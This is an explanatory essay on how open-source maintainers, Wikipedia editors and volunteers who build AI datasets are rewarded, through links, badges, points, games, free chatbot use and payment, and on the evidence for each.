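Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change. Its maintainers, the people who look after it, often earn their living indirectly. A programmer visits a project's website to read the instructions, sees that the maintainer also offers a paid version or paid advice, and becomes a customer. Visits can also lead to a job offer or a good reputation for the maintainer.

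"Vibe coding" threatens this arrangement. A user describes the program they want, and an AI agent chooses and combines open-source components whose names the user may never learn. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) cite Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have grown, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation are down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue is down almost 80%. These figures come from one business, and there is no comparison group to show how much of the decline AI caused.

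The title's prediction comes from an economic model in which AI has two effects. AI makes new software cheaper to write, which encourages people to start projects, but it also reduces what they earn from sharing them. In the main version, Koren and colleagues assume that a maintainer's reward is proportional to the number of people who use the project directly. If 70% of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls by 70%. With their preferred settings, development costs fall by about 12%, which makes up for only an 11% drop in the reward.

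The number of shared projects then falls by 70% too, and users are about 36% worse off even though AI has made each project easier to use. But this 70% fall comes straight from the assumption about rewards, because the number of shared projects in the model is proportional to the reward per user. Other figures, such as how readily users switch between projects, come from studies of related markets, including video games. The paper shows that open source would shrink badly if attention were its only source of income, but it doesn't measure how many maintainers depend on attention alone.

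Many open-source maintainers have rewards that don't depend on visitors to their projects. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. An engineer whose employer pays her to maintain a project keeps her salary when visitors disappear. But if AI users brought in nothing, at least 84% of maintainers' rewards would have to come from such steady sources to keep as many people starting projects as before. Koren and colleagues doubt that funding in many parts of open source comes close to that.

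They suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers based on how much their software is used, as Spotify does with musicians. This would be much easier than paying web page authors based on how much their pages influence an answer, because a coding agent has to load a component by name and can record that it did. In their model, an AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much revenue as a direct user, so a small symbolic payment would not be enough.

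### Proposals to bring the readers back

The simplest remedy is a more prominent link. In November 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies to make clear where their information comes from and to give people more opportunities to visit and contribute to the sources. It also asked them to get Wikipedia's content through its paid service for large users, which would help cover costs. The payment helps the foundation even if nobody clicks, but it doesn't bring in new editors. An invitation such as "This article has no photograph of the bridge. Do you have one?" might attract some, and would give users a better reason to click than a small citation number at the end of a sentence.

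Creative Commons, which publishes the licences that many free works carry, proposed a system called CC signals in June 2025. The holder of a collection would attach a notice, readable by both people and machines, stating what it expects from AI developers that use the collection. Every version of the notice asked for credit. A holder could also ask for money or practical help for itself, for a contribution to shared resources in general, or for the developer to keep its AI system open. As proposed, the signals relied largely on goodwill, like the instructions in robots.txt, so a developer that ignored one would be more likely to harm its reputation than to be sued. The signals also wouldn't help a willing developer credit the source of an answer that comes from training, because the developer still can't identify the page behind it.

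Another idea is to reward contributors with use of the chatbot itself. An early proposal for such a "credit economy" would give every user 100 credits a month, worth about a cent each, and charge one credit per question. Everyone would get this allowance because almost everyone has written something that models learned from. Users could earn more credits by rating the chatbot's answers, worth about $10 an hour, or by linking an account that shows they are active on a site such as Wikipedia or GitHub, where programmers share code. Active GitHub users would get 50 extra credits a month.

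The extra credits would be worth $6 a year, too little for any serious contributor to notice. They are meant to attract new contributors, since someone who joins Wikipedia for free questions may find that they like editing. The scheme would give credits for being active rather than for each edit, to discourage people from making hundreds of useless edits, but some would still do the minimum. It also works only if people run out of free questions. Chatbot companies give away plenty of free use to attract customers, which leaves people little reason to earn more.

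The proposal is more promising for whole communities, which could receive many credits and decide together how to use them. Wikipedia's editors might exchange theirs for computing services, and programmers on GitHub might give some to the maintainers of neglected projects. At a later stage, communities could spend credits on votes about how the AI system operates, and use those votes to demand better links.

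## Badges, leaderboards and awards

A link in an AI answer may bring a contributor new readers, but recognition usually comes from people she already works with, as a badge beside her username, a place in a ranking or a message of thanks. *Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) describes badges as status symbols that typically have no explicit value. They cost almost nothing to give, and some volunteers work hard to earn them.

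### How recognition can change behaviour

Someone who corrects a date on Wikipedia often hears nothing about it. If another editor gives her an award, she learns that somebody noticed and approved. Other editors can see the award, so it gives her some status. It may also make her see herself as a member of the community, and members are more willing to do dull jobs such as settling an argument about sources.

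Recognition gives people a goal only if they know about it in advance. If a site promises a badge for 600 votes, someone with 550 has a reason to cast another 50. But the site also has to set an exact rule, which people can then satisfy with as little effort as possible. An unexpected award needs no such rule, because the giver can look at everything a person has done and decide afterwards. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, counts this as an advantage of awards over money. If an award is given every month, though, people will soon expect it and can then aim for it.

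### Barnstars for Wikipedia's busiest editors

Wikipedia's editors can give one another a barnstar, a picture of a star posted on the recipient's page with a few words of praise. Busy editors get more barnstars, so comparing editors who have them with those who don't cannot show whether the award leads people to do more work. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, avoided this problem by giving barnstars at random.

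Researchers started with the 144,120 people who had edited English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days and kept the 1% with the most edits. They removed anyone who already had a barnstar or special administrative powers, picked 200 of the rest at random, gave 100 of them a barnstar, and followed both groups for 90 days.

Restivo and van de Rijt report that the award raised median productivity by 60%. They measured each person's article edits as a multiple of their total for the 30 days before the award. The medians were 2.94 with a barnstar and 2.21 without, a difference of 33%. The 60% is correct if both medians include the 30 days before the award, which count as 1. Subtracting that leaves 1.94 and 1.21, which differ by 60%. On that reading, an editor who kept up the old pace for the 90 days after the award would have 3 left, so both groups slowed down, but the people with barnstars slowed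 down less.

The gap stayed about the same throughout the 90 days. Nineteen people made no edits in that time, and only five of them had received a barnstar.

Other editors later gave more barnstars to 12 people in the award group and to two in the other group. The 12 had not been more productive than the other recipients beforehand, so Restivo and van de Rijt think the first award raised their standing. But with so few people, the test could easily have missed a real difference in productivity.

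In a 2014 follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt also gave awards to two groups of less active editors, who were still among the busiest tenth. The awards increased work only in the top 1%. They had no significant effect on work in the two lower groups, where recipients were more likely to stop editing altogether. This may be because people who learn they do more than average decide they have done enough, an explanation Gallus mentions in connection with another online community.

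The follow-up probably does not independently confirm the original result, because both reports most likely cover the same 200 people. In each, exactly 19 of the 200 most active editors made no further edits.

### An edelweiss for newcomers

Gallus tested an award for beginners on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing new editors quickly. Several respected editors helped set up the award, called "Edelweiss with Star", and lent their usernames to it. It appeared under Wikipedia's Swiss portal, so it looked more official than a barnstar from a stranger.

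About 3,000 people made their first article edit each month. A program selected the roughly 500 who had contributed at least twice, with five days or more between their first and last edits, since people who never came back would not see an award. Gallus then checked each account and excluded vandals, advertisers, second accounts and anyone whose article edits had all disappeared. A random draw picked 150 winners from the remaining 370 or so. Each winner got a message on their personal discussion page and a place on a public list.

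Gallus repeated this for 11 months, from September 2012 to July 2013. Excluding accounts that Wikipedia later blocked, 1,617 people received the award and 2,390 did not. The table shows how many of them made at least one edit of any kind in each period.

| Period after the award | With the award | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| Months 1 to 3 | 52% | 47% |
| Months 4 to 6 | 34% | 31% |
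| Months 7 to 9 | 27% | 24% |
| Months 10 to 12 | 26% | 23% |
| Months 13 to 15 | 21% | 20% |

The difference was statistically significant for a year, but not after that. For every 150 awards, about ten more people were active in the first month, and four or five more towards the end of the year. The gain was modest, but the award was only a picture and a message.

Some of the early activity was people writing about the award. Excluding edits to the award's page and to people's own pages reduces the first-month gap from seven percentage points to five. Counting only edits to articles, the gap was four points, 36% against 32%.

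Recipients were also more active in the community. In the first month, 19% of them wrote on discussion pages, compared with 13% of non-recipients. One had meant only to make occasional corrections but started a first article after the award. Only 94 winners (about 6%) copied the award to their main user page, where it would be more visible. Gallus treats this as the lowest estimate of how many cared about status, because others may have thought displaying the award was boastful. The low figure still suggests that most winners valued something other than showing off.

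The later figures reflect more than the first award, because a committee chose some winners for a second and third star during the first six months, and editors who stay active have more chances to receive thanks from others.

The winners did not know that a computer had drawn their names at random. The message mentioned more than 4,000 newcomers as potential candidates, so they could reasonably believe that somebody had chosen them for their work. A message that explained the draw would probably have had less effect. An organiser who wants to copy the scheme honestly would have to choose winners on merit or tell people about the lottery.

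Newcomers in Gallus's study stayed longer after an award, while moderately active editors in Restivo and van de Rijt's study left sooner. The official backing of Gallus's award may explain the difference, or newcomers may need encouragement that people with hundreds of edits do not. Giving awards with and without official backing to both groups would show which explanation is right.

### Replications and null results

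Gallus warned against relying on a single surprising experiment. If only one in twenty ideas of this kind were true, a significant result like this one would have about a 51% chance of being true, and a few independent replications would raise that chance a lot. Those replications do not seem to have been done. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) reviews experiments on keeping new Wikipedia editors and cites Gallus's result, but no replication of it.

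Other attempts to keep newcomers have often failed. According to Zhou and colleagues' review, a tutorial in the form of a game did not significantly increase later contributions. A homepage with suggested tasks, tested on 244,060 newcomers in 27 Wikipedia communities, led slightly more people to make a first edit but did not keep them. Neither programme gave people an award for work they had done, so these results do not contradict Gallus. But they make it less likely that just any friendly addition to a website would have had the same effect as an award.

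Zhou and colleagues also studied plain feedback. English Wikipedia assigns each newcomer a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of newcomers' questions never get a reply. Of the newcomers who got a reply, 22% edited an article in the next 14 days, compared with an estimated 20% of similar newcomers who got none. The estimated difference was about half as large when the researchers counted from the same moment for both groups. A reply made no detectable difference to newcomers who did not know what to work on, so an organiser may have to offer them a task as well as a reply.

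### Working towards a badge

Stack Overflow has more than 100 badges and publishes the rules for earning them. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) looked at two badges for voting on other people's posts. "Civic Duty" required 300 votes, and "Electorate" required 600 votes on questions, with at least one question vote for every four answer votes. Users could see how many votes they still needed.

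People voted much more in the days before they earned either badge, then almost immediately returned to nearly their usual rate. While working towards Electorate, they also voted less on answers, which didn't count towards the 600 votes it required. They kept asking and answering questions at a fairly steady rate, so most of the extra voting took up time they would otherwise have spent off the site.

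Anderson and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each user has a preferred mix of activities, such as one vote for every nine other actions, and incurs a penalty for departing from it. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so doubling the shift quadruples the penalty. After every action, the user also has some chance of leaving the site for good. A user with 100 votes may leave before reaching the 600 needed for the badge, so the badge justifies only a small change of habits, while a user with 590 will almost certainly earn it and has good reason to hurry. Once users have the badge, nothing in the model keeps them from returning to their preferred mix.

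The model can also help designers set thresholds. A badge stops motivating people once they earn it, so the best threshold is often surprisingly high, though not so high that everyone gives up. Two badges for the same activity work better when their thresholds are far apart. Points that earn authorship can also stop motivating people once they have enough, and some MMTEB contributors finished on exactly the 10 points they needed.

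Anderson and colleagues had no comparison group of users without badges, so badges may not have caused all of the rise they saw. A user who votes 30 times every Sunday and once on every other day casts 30 of his 36 weekly votes on Sundays. His 600th vote will therefore fall on a Sunday about five times in six, whether or not he knows it earns a badge. A graph that lines up many such users by the day they earned the badge will show a peak on that day, even though nobody changed their behaviour.

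In *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) proved that lining up the data in this way creates such a bump. They then fitted a model to 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019, allowing each person to respond differently. About 20% voted far more as the badge came near, and most of them almost completely stopped voting after earning it. More than 40% showed no response. The alignment alone should produce a bump about as high after the badge as before it, so the sudden drop that Anderson and colleagues found probably came from the 20% who responded strongly.

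Hoernle and colleagues surveyed 70 active users, and 24% named badges as one of their motives. A badge for voting can therefore prompt a short burst of votes from perhaps one user in five. An organiser who wants steady work for a year would need a long series of badges or a different reward.

### OpenAssistant's delayed points

OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant, so that anyone could use them to train a chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a points system designed to reward more than speed. Answering as the assistant, which could require research, earned more points than writing an opening request. Points raised a volunteer's level and their position on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

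Volunteers received a large part of their points only after other users had judged their work. Writers could keep earning points for an answer that readers ranked highly, and could lose points if readers marked it as spam or voted it down. This resembles a piece rate with strict checks, except that organisers can take back points more easily than wages. Moderators also had a private "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative votes they had received. Keeping it private was sensible, because a public ranking would have led some trolls to compete for the top position.

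Giving more points for answers did not balance the work. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full collection, 52,159 contained only an opening request. Opening requests were quick to write and popular with volunteers, and the organisers had to choose by lottery which ones to continue. The shortage of answers might have been worse without the extra points, but many volunteers said they enjoyed answering most anyway.

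A small number of people wrote a large share of OpenAssistant's messages, and Kilcher and colleagues think some users may have entered text by automated means. Leaderboards can encourage both, but enthusiasm for the project can too. OpenAssistant had no version without points, so it is unclear how much the leaderboard contributed.

### Aya's prizes and quality score

The Aya project collected requests and answers in 65 languages from volunteers around the world. At first, it awarded points mainly for the amount of work done. A new example earned two points, and rating and editing an existing one earned up to three (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*). Volunteers could see daily, weekly and overall leaderboards and filter them by language. A program on the project's chat server also named the top ten contributors each day.

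Contributors earned certificates and Aya clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, with a different package at each level. The organisers found no carrier for Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated $294, so volunteers in these places could qualify for clothing but not receive it.

Counting contributions also rewards people who have misunderstood the task. One person submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic, more than enough for the second prize level. Each entry contained the beginning of a text and its continuation, with no instruction to continue it, instead of a question and an answer.

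About halfway through the project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score, which took account of other volunteers' opinions:

Aya Score = number of edits × (average rating − 3) + number of new examples × share with positive reviews

Reviewers rated edits from 1, much worse than the original, to 5, much better. If a volunteer's average rating was below 3, their edits added nothing to their score. A volunteer who made 200 edits with an average rating of 4 and submitted 300 new examples, 80% of which got positive reviews, would score 200 × 1 + 300 × 0.8 = 440.

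If reviewers check every contribution, an edit rated 5 adds two points, one rated 3 adds nothing, and one rated 1 usually takes two points away. A new example adds one point if the reviewer likes it and nothing if not. A volunteer can therefore lose points for careless edits but not for careless new examples. Someone with 1,000 edits rated 3.5 gets 500 points, more than the 400 for someone with 200 edits rated 5. Because reviewers compare an edit with the original, improving a terrible answer earns more points than correcting the last mistake in a good one.

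After the score appeared, volunteers submitted more work and wrote longer answers. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, which is plausible, but all volunteers got the score at the same time, and people joined and left throughout the project. The guidelines also urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, so answers might have grown longer without the score.

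Longer answers are not necessarily better. In the Aya dataset, one answer to a question asking for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia gives Salvador, the year it was founded and a description of its colonial architecture. The extra detail might interest a tourist but wouldn't help someone who only wanted the name. Across the dataset, the correlation between length and reviewers' approval was 0.27, so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in approval. Even that may overstate the value of length, because the project had told its volunteers that fuller answers were better.

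Peer ratings also depend on having enough volunteers. In 12 of Aya's languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. A quality score is hard to trust when the reviewers are few and may know one another, and a leaderboard creates little competition in a language with one contributor.

### Chasing points, giving up, and rewarding the same people

People can raise almost any count without doing more useful work. One Wikipedia editor may prepare a whole article and save it once, while another corrects ten commas and saves ten times. Gallus decided against counting edits for this reason. Restivo and van de Rijt did count edits, so their result shows that award recipients saved changes more often than the other group, but not how good the changes were.

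Leaderboards can also discourage newcomers, a problem that badges mostly avoid. *Steering User Behavior With Badges* (Huttenlocher, 2013), a set of slides, notes that badges are not explicitly competitive, whereas prizes for rank are. Any number of people can earn a badge for casting 600 votes, but only ten can be in the top ten. A volunteer who joined Aya in its eighth month and translated 20 proverbs would be thousands of points behind. Aya probably reduced this problem with daily and weekly leaderboards, which gave newcomers a fresh start, and with separate leaderboards for each language, which had fewer competitors. Neither Aya nor OpenAssistant tested its leaderboards against a version without them, so nobody knows how many people they discouraged.

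Gallus tried to limit disappointment. Newcomers who missed the first award had most likely never heard of it, but first-round winners knew about the second and third stars and might have been working for them. Gallus therefore had the committee choose who received those stars, since a random draw could have passed over people who had earned another one.

Recognition also tends to go to people who already have plenty of it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) reports that more than 90% of Stack Overflow users with an editing badge have only the bronze one and make few edits. The 14,276 who reached silver, including 2,687 who went on to gold, made the vast majority of the site's edits. The badges fairly reflect who did the work, but they give everyone else little encouragement.

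Wikipedia's "Thanks" button, which lets one editor thank another for a particular edit, has a similar problem. *WIKI THANKS* (2015) found that the people who received the most thanks had been editing longer than those who sent the most. *Thanks for Stopping By* (2019) reports that most thanks go from less experienced editors to more experienced ones. People were more active shortly after someone thanked them, but most were already committed editors, and active editors also do more that deserves thanks. Thanks seem unlikely to have a lasting effect on someone who has edited every day for ten years.

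An organiser could give beginners more of the recognition, but only up to a point. Gallus argues that awards keep their value by being rare. If every newcomer gets an edelweiss, it works like a welcome message. An older study in Zhou and colleagues' review found that personal welcomes slowed the decline in newcomers' editing, while generic invitations made it worse. A short note about a proverb a volunteer translated especially well might encourage her more than a badge that everyone has, but someone would have to read her translations to write it.

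## Enjoyment, learning and free use

Santy and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of how data can arise as a by-product. It records the layout of its owner's home while it cleans. The owner wants a clean floor and makes no extra effort to supply data. Data for language models can arise similarly when people play a game, take a test to learn about themselves, or use a chatbot for free. The organiser pays no wages but has to offer something people want, and the offer affects who takes part and what data they produce.

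### How the ESP Game checked its players

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn put the ESP Game online in 2003, when computers were poor at recognising what a photograph showed. Google's image search relied on file names, so it could easily miss a picture of a dog if the file was called "holiday12".

The game paired two strangers who could not communicate with each other, showed both the same picture and had them type words. When both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on, and the game kept the word as a label. Once enough pairs had agreed on "dog", the game banned that word for the picture, so later pairs had to find others, such as "grass" or "ball".

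Players wanted points for matching a stranger's word, and the easiest way to match was to describe the picture. Suppose each player types the right word, "dog", 80% of the time and otherwise types one of 20 wrong words at random. Both type "dog" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and they type the same wrong word only 0.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 20). More than 99% of the words they agree on are right. Nobody has to know the correct answer in advance or pay someone to check it.

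This works only if players make different mistakes. Two people who both think a dolphin is a fish will agree on "fish". Players could also cheat by arranging to type "a" for every picture, so it matters that they can't choose or contact their partners.

A pair of players produced about 3.9 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could have labelled all 425 million images in Google's index in a month, but that would have taken 120,000 hours of play every day. The game eventually collected at least 36 million labels, which at the same rate would have taken roughly 308,000 hours of play. Paying players $5 an hour for that time would have cost about $1.5 million. Google licensed the game in 2006 to improve its image search.

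### Games that collect language

A game that collects one-word labels can check them by whether two strangers type the same word, such as "dog". A game that collects sentences needs another way to check them, because two strangers will almost never write the same paragraph about why a joke is funny.

In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) had players write yes/no questions that would mislead a rival AI. Players earned extra points for using particular phrases, so the researchers could get more questions about size, for example, by offering points for "larger than". The game produced 14,343 questions. People answered 94.1% of them correctly, while models far larger than the one in the game scored well below that.

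Players get an immediate result from the rival AI, and beating it is fun. But they can beat it with a question whose official answer is wrong. Paid contributors to SOOHAK and Humanity's Last Exam can beat AI models the same way. Someone still has to do the less enjoyable work of checking the answers.

Games may be most useful for collecting conversation, because people's real conversations are usually private. Santy and colleagues mention researchers who collected dialogue from players working together in Minecraft, a building game. They also mention *Human or Not*, a game in which people chatted and guessed whether their partner was a machine. Players can use pseudonyms and talk about an imaginary world, so they reveal less about themselves.

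Few such games have lasted, and Santy and colleagues know of no long-running effort to collect machine-learning data through them. AI researchers seldom know how to design a good game, and the tasks that produce useful data can be dull to play. A researcher might want ten thousand similar questions about time, but a player may tire of them after six. Adapting an existing game avoids part of this problem, since somebody else has already made it enjoyable.

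Better AI can also make a game obsolete. Labels such as "dog" lose their value once software can supply them, and a game about fooling an AI becomes frustrating when the AI is rarely wrong. Scientific projects such as Foldit, in which players fold proteins, have lasted longer, possibly because each new protein is a different puzzle and players can see a purpose beyond the score.

### Personal results in place of pay

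LabintheWild is a website where people take part in psychology and design experiments and then learn how they compare with others. In *LabintheWild*, Reinecke and Gajos (2015) say they chose not to pay participants, partly because payment would have reduced the number and variety of people taking part. Their budget was limited, and not everyone can receive money online. Payment would also have required people to register.

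Between July 2012 and April 2014, people completed 744,739 sessions across 11 experiments, an average of more than a thousand a day. They mostly heard about the site from one another, through social media and news sites.

Recruitment depended heavily on whether people were curious about the personal result. In one experiment, participants did the very boring task of clicking on dots for about five minutes. The researchers wrote a program that guessed people's age from their mouse movements and advertised the experiment as "Can we guess your age?" It attracted 556,330 participants, while "How fast is your memory?", which was on the front page for the same four months, attracted 1,121.

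To compare quality, Reinecke and Gajos repeated an earlier laboratory study in which people saw websites for half a second each and rated their appeal. Everyone rated each site twice. The correlation between a person's two sets of ratings would be near 1 if they rated consistently and near 0 if they clicked at random. The table compares the laboratory group with online participants from Canada and the United States.

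| Group | People | Correlation of 0.60 or more | Correlation of 0.80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | 20 | 100% | 75% |
| LabintheWild, aged 18 to 24 | 199 | 97% | 86% |
| LabintheWild, all ages | 10,735 | 92% | 51% |

The young volunteers were about as consistent as the laboratory group, who were also students. Reinecke and Gajos conclude that most of the wider group also did as well as people in the laboratory, but the last column gives less support to that, because only half of the wider group reached a level that three quarters of the laboratory group reached. The comparison is rough, since the laboratory group had just 20 people and the online version used fewer websites, but it does show that very few volunteers answered at random.

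Volunteers who took part to learn about themselves had little reason to answer carelessly. Someone who rates websites carelessly gets a meaningless description of her own taste, whereas a careless worker on MTurk is paid the same if nobody notices. Participants have less reason to be honest when their results include a score they can boast about. One participant challenged others on Twitter to beat 35 out of 36 on a social intelligence test, and a person who wants to win that contest may look up the answers.

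The comparison with laboratory participants does not show how paid online workers would have done on the same test. The session count also includes only people who finished. A bored volunteer can leave freely, while a paid worker who leaves may lose the fee. Dropout could therefore improve volunteers' data by removing uninterested people, but it could also make the remaining sample less typical. To measure this, a study would need to offer participants either money or a personal result at random and count everyone who starts.

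LabintheWild's participants came from a wider mix of countries than MTurk's workers. About 66% lived outside the United States, whereas 81% of MTurk workers in an earlier survey came from India or the United States. LabintheWild's participants ranged in age from 5 to 99, but about 73% were at college or had a degree. In *Volunteer-Based Online Studies With Older Adults and People with Disabilities*, Li, Gajos and Reinecke used four of the site's experiments, with 355,656 participants, to study groups that researchers find especially hard to recruit.

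Retention was poor, with new visitors making up 88.4% of the total. The researchers added an experiment only about every two months, so people had little to come back for. The method would not keep a translator working for a year, but it suits language projects that need five minutes from each of many people, such as a quiz that predicts where someone grew up from the words they use.

### WildChat and the people who wanted a free chatbot

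From 2023, the WildChat project gave users free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers collect their conversations and some technical information, such as browser details. In return for help with things like recipes and code, users gave researchers a record of what people ask chatbots, which AI companies mostly keep private.

The first release of WildChat had 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The largest version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, has 4,743,336, according to its page. It includes toxic material and is open only to researchers who justify their need for it. Another version, without that restriction, has about 3.2 million conversations, and its licence lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source. The credit goes to the dataset, and users appear only as a country, a state and a code for their internet address.

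Free access shaped the WildChat collection. Only 46% of the conversations in its first release were in English. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat collections, compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the researchers behind Arena. It found a distinct group of requests in WildChat for help writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and a group of conversations about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat also contained more creative writing. A developer would get a different idea of what users want depending on which collection they trained on.

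People also made explicit requests and tried to get round the models' safety rules. Such conversations are useful for studying misuse but a nuisance for studying ordinary work. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed them before sampling 100,000 conversations for analysis.

Some of the traffic may not have come from ordinary users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, describes huge spikes in the later data and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this "non-conversational activity". It also excludes 3,099 internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. A free model attracts people who want to run a program on it as well as people who want to chat, and the organiser pays for both.

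### Arena's votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. After she votes for the better answer, the site reveals the models' names. Visitors can also choose models by name, but votes cast that way do not affect the public ranking.

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for comparing competitors in pairs. It gives each AI model a strength, and the probability that A beats B is:

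strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. Arena also adjusts for style, because a voter may prefer an answer for its appearance.

By June 2026, the site had collected 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so people usually take the free answer without voting. Those who vote have little to gain from checking facts, and a confident mistake may beat a cautious correct answer. Still, a 2024 paper by Arena's researchers found that the votes agreed well with experts' ratings.

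Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that voting sites like Arena draw mostly technology enthusiasts. Arena adds to this appeal by letting visitors try unreleased models under code names. A software developer may enjoy that, but a retired nurse who wants help with a letter probably won't care, so her idea of a good answer will have less influence on the ranking.

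Arena now earns money from these votes. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations, based on users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so these figures reflect the recent pace of sales and don't guarantee a year's income. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The company had been valued at $1.7 billion in January.

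Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users keep ownership of what they write but give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use it and "derive revenue or other remuneration" from it. Arena may pass their requests to model developers, who may not have to keep them confidential. It may identify contributors only by an anonymous label. The terms also ban anyone from paying or accepting money for votes. This protects the ranking from developers who want to buy first place, but it also rules out paying voters, which is the most obvious way to reward them.

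### Whether free use is a fair exchange

Arena's voters do much the same job as annotators who are paid to rank answers. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor and Scale AI, which pay their contributors. Unlike paid annotators, voters ask their own questions, stop when they like and get answers they can use. Scale AI also runs a rival ranking that relies on unpaid votes, and one of its product managers told Bloomberg that contributors see free access as a perk because the models typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

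That overstates the saving for most people, who would otherwise use a free chatbot, not buy several expensive subscriptions. But the money they give up is also small. Arena had about 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, so dividing its entire revenue among them would give each only $10 a year. Someone who regularly uses its best models probably gets more value than that from the exchange.

People who voted before the business existed have a better complaint. An earlier introduction to the site told users that LMArena collected prompts and votes for research and might publish them. When LMArena became a company in 2025, it admitted that it had not fully worked out a business model. A student who voted in 2023 to help a university project did not agree to help build a company worth $3.1 billion. Arena still gives the public a free ranking, and in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* it has promised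 since July 2025 to release all the votes behind that ranking.

People complete reCAPTCHA tests, which von Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2008, in order to do something else, such as buy a concert ticket. Originally, they proved they were human by typing two distorted words. The system checked their answer for one word against a stored solution. The other was a word in a scanned book that software could not read, and their answers helped to transcribe the book. Later versions collected labels for pictures that could help self-driving cars.

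The defence of reCAPTCHA is that websites need to keep out bots anyway, so the effort might as well be useful, but the known word was enough to test users, and the second was extra work for somebody else. Users also couldn't refuse without giving up what they came for, such as a ticket. Santy and colleagues think reCAPTCHA has made it less clear whether people are taking part voluntarily or being forced to, and cite studies in which users found it annoying. It is still widely used almost two decades later, while the ESP Game, which people enjoyed, did not last. A data project can therefore survive without goodwill if it controls access to something people need.

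Commercial chatbots usually offer a more useful service than a word puzzle, and most let people refuse to have their chats used for training. But training on consumers' chats is usually the default, as King and colleagues found, so the exchange is easy to miss, and many users don't know about it. WildChat users gave up more privacy, because strangers can read their conversations, but they had to agree before they started.

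A developer can collect many conversations even if it asks people first. WildChat collected a million in just over a year from people who agreed to share them, although it offered them free use of a model that many might otherwise have had to pay for. A company could make a similar offer by giving users who share their chats a higher limit on free use. It would get fewer conversations than it does by collecting them by default, and from a less typical group of people, but those users would know what they were exchanging.

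## What payment does to voluntary motivation

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood, even though offering more money for something usually increases its supply. Many people give blood to help strangers, and payment might weaken that motive. Any project that starts paying people who have been translating or correcting text for free runs the same risk, known as crowding out.

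*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) cites a 1973 study by William Upton in which offering money attracted new blood donors but led regular donors to give less. Total donations could rise or fall, depending on the size of the two groups. If 100 regulars go from four donations a year to three, the blood bank needs to make up the loss with 100 newcomers who each give once. A translation project that replaced regulars' work with newcomers' work in this way could keep its total output and still lose work from its best translators.

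### Why a reward can reduce effort

In 1973 Mark Lepper and colleagues ran an experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. As Santy and colleagues describe it, some children drew for a promised reward, some got an unexpected reward, and the rest got nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had been promised one spent significantly less time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also rated slightly lower. The unexpected reward did no harm, so the harm seems to have come from drawing in order to get a reward.

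One explanation is a loss of autonomy. People like to feel that they have chosen what they do, and a reward can turn a hobby into an obligation. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), a study of donations to programmers, quotes a programmer who did not want donations: "I would feel pressed to implement whatever they want."

Payment may also weaken voluntary motivation because people infer their motives partly from their own behaviour. A woman who translates every evening without pay can conclude that she loves the language. Once she is paid, she may decide that she does it for the money, and stop when the payments end.

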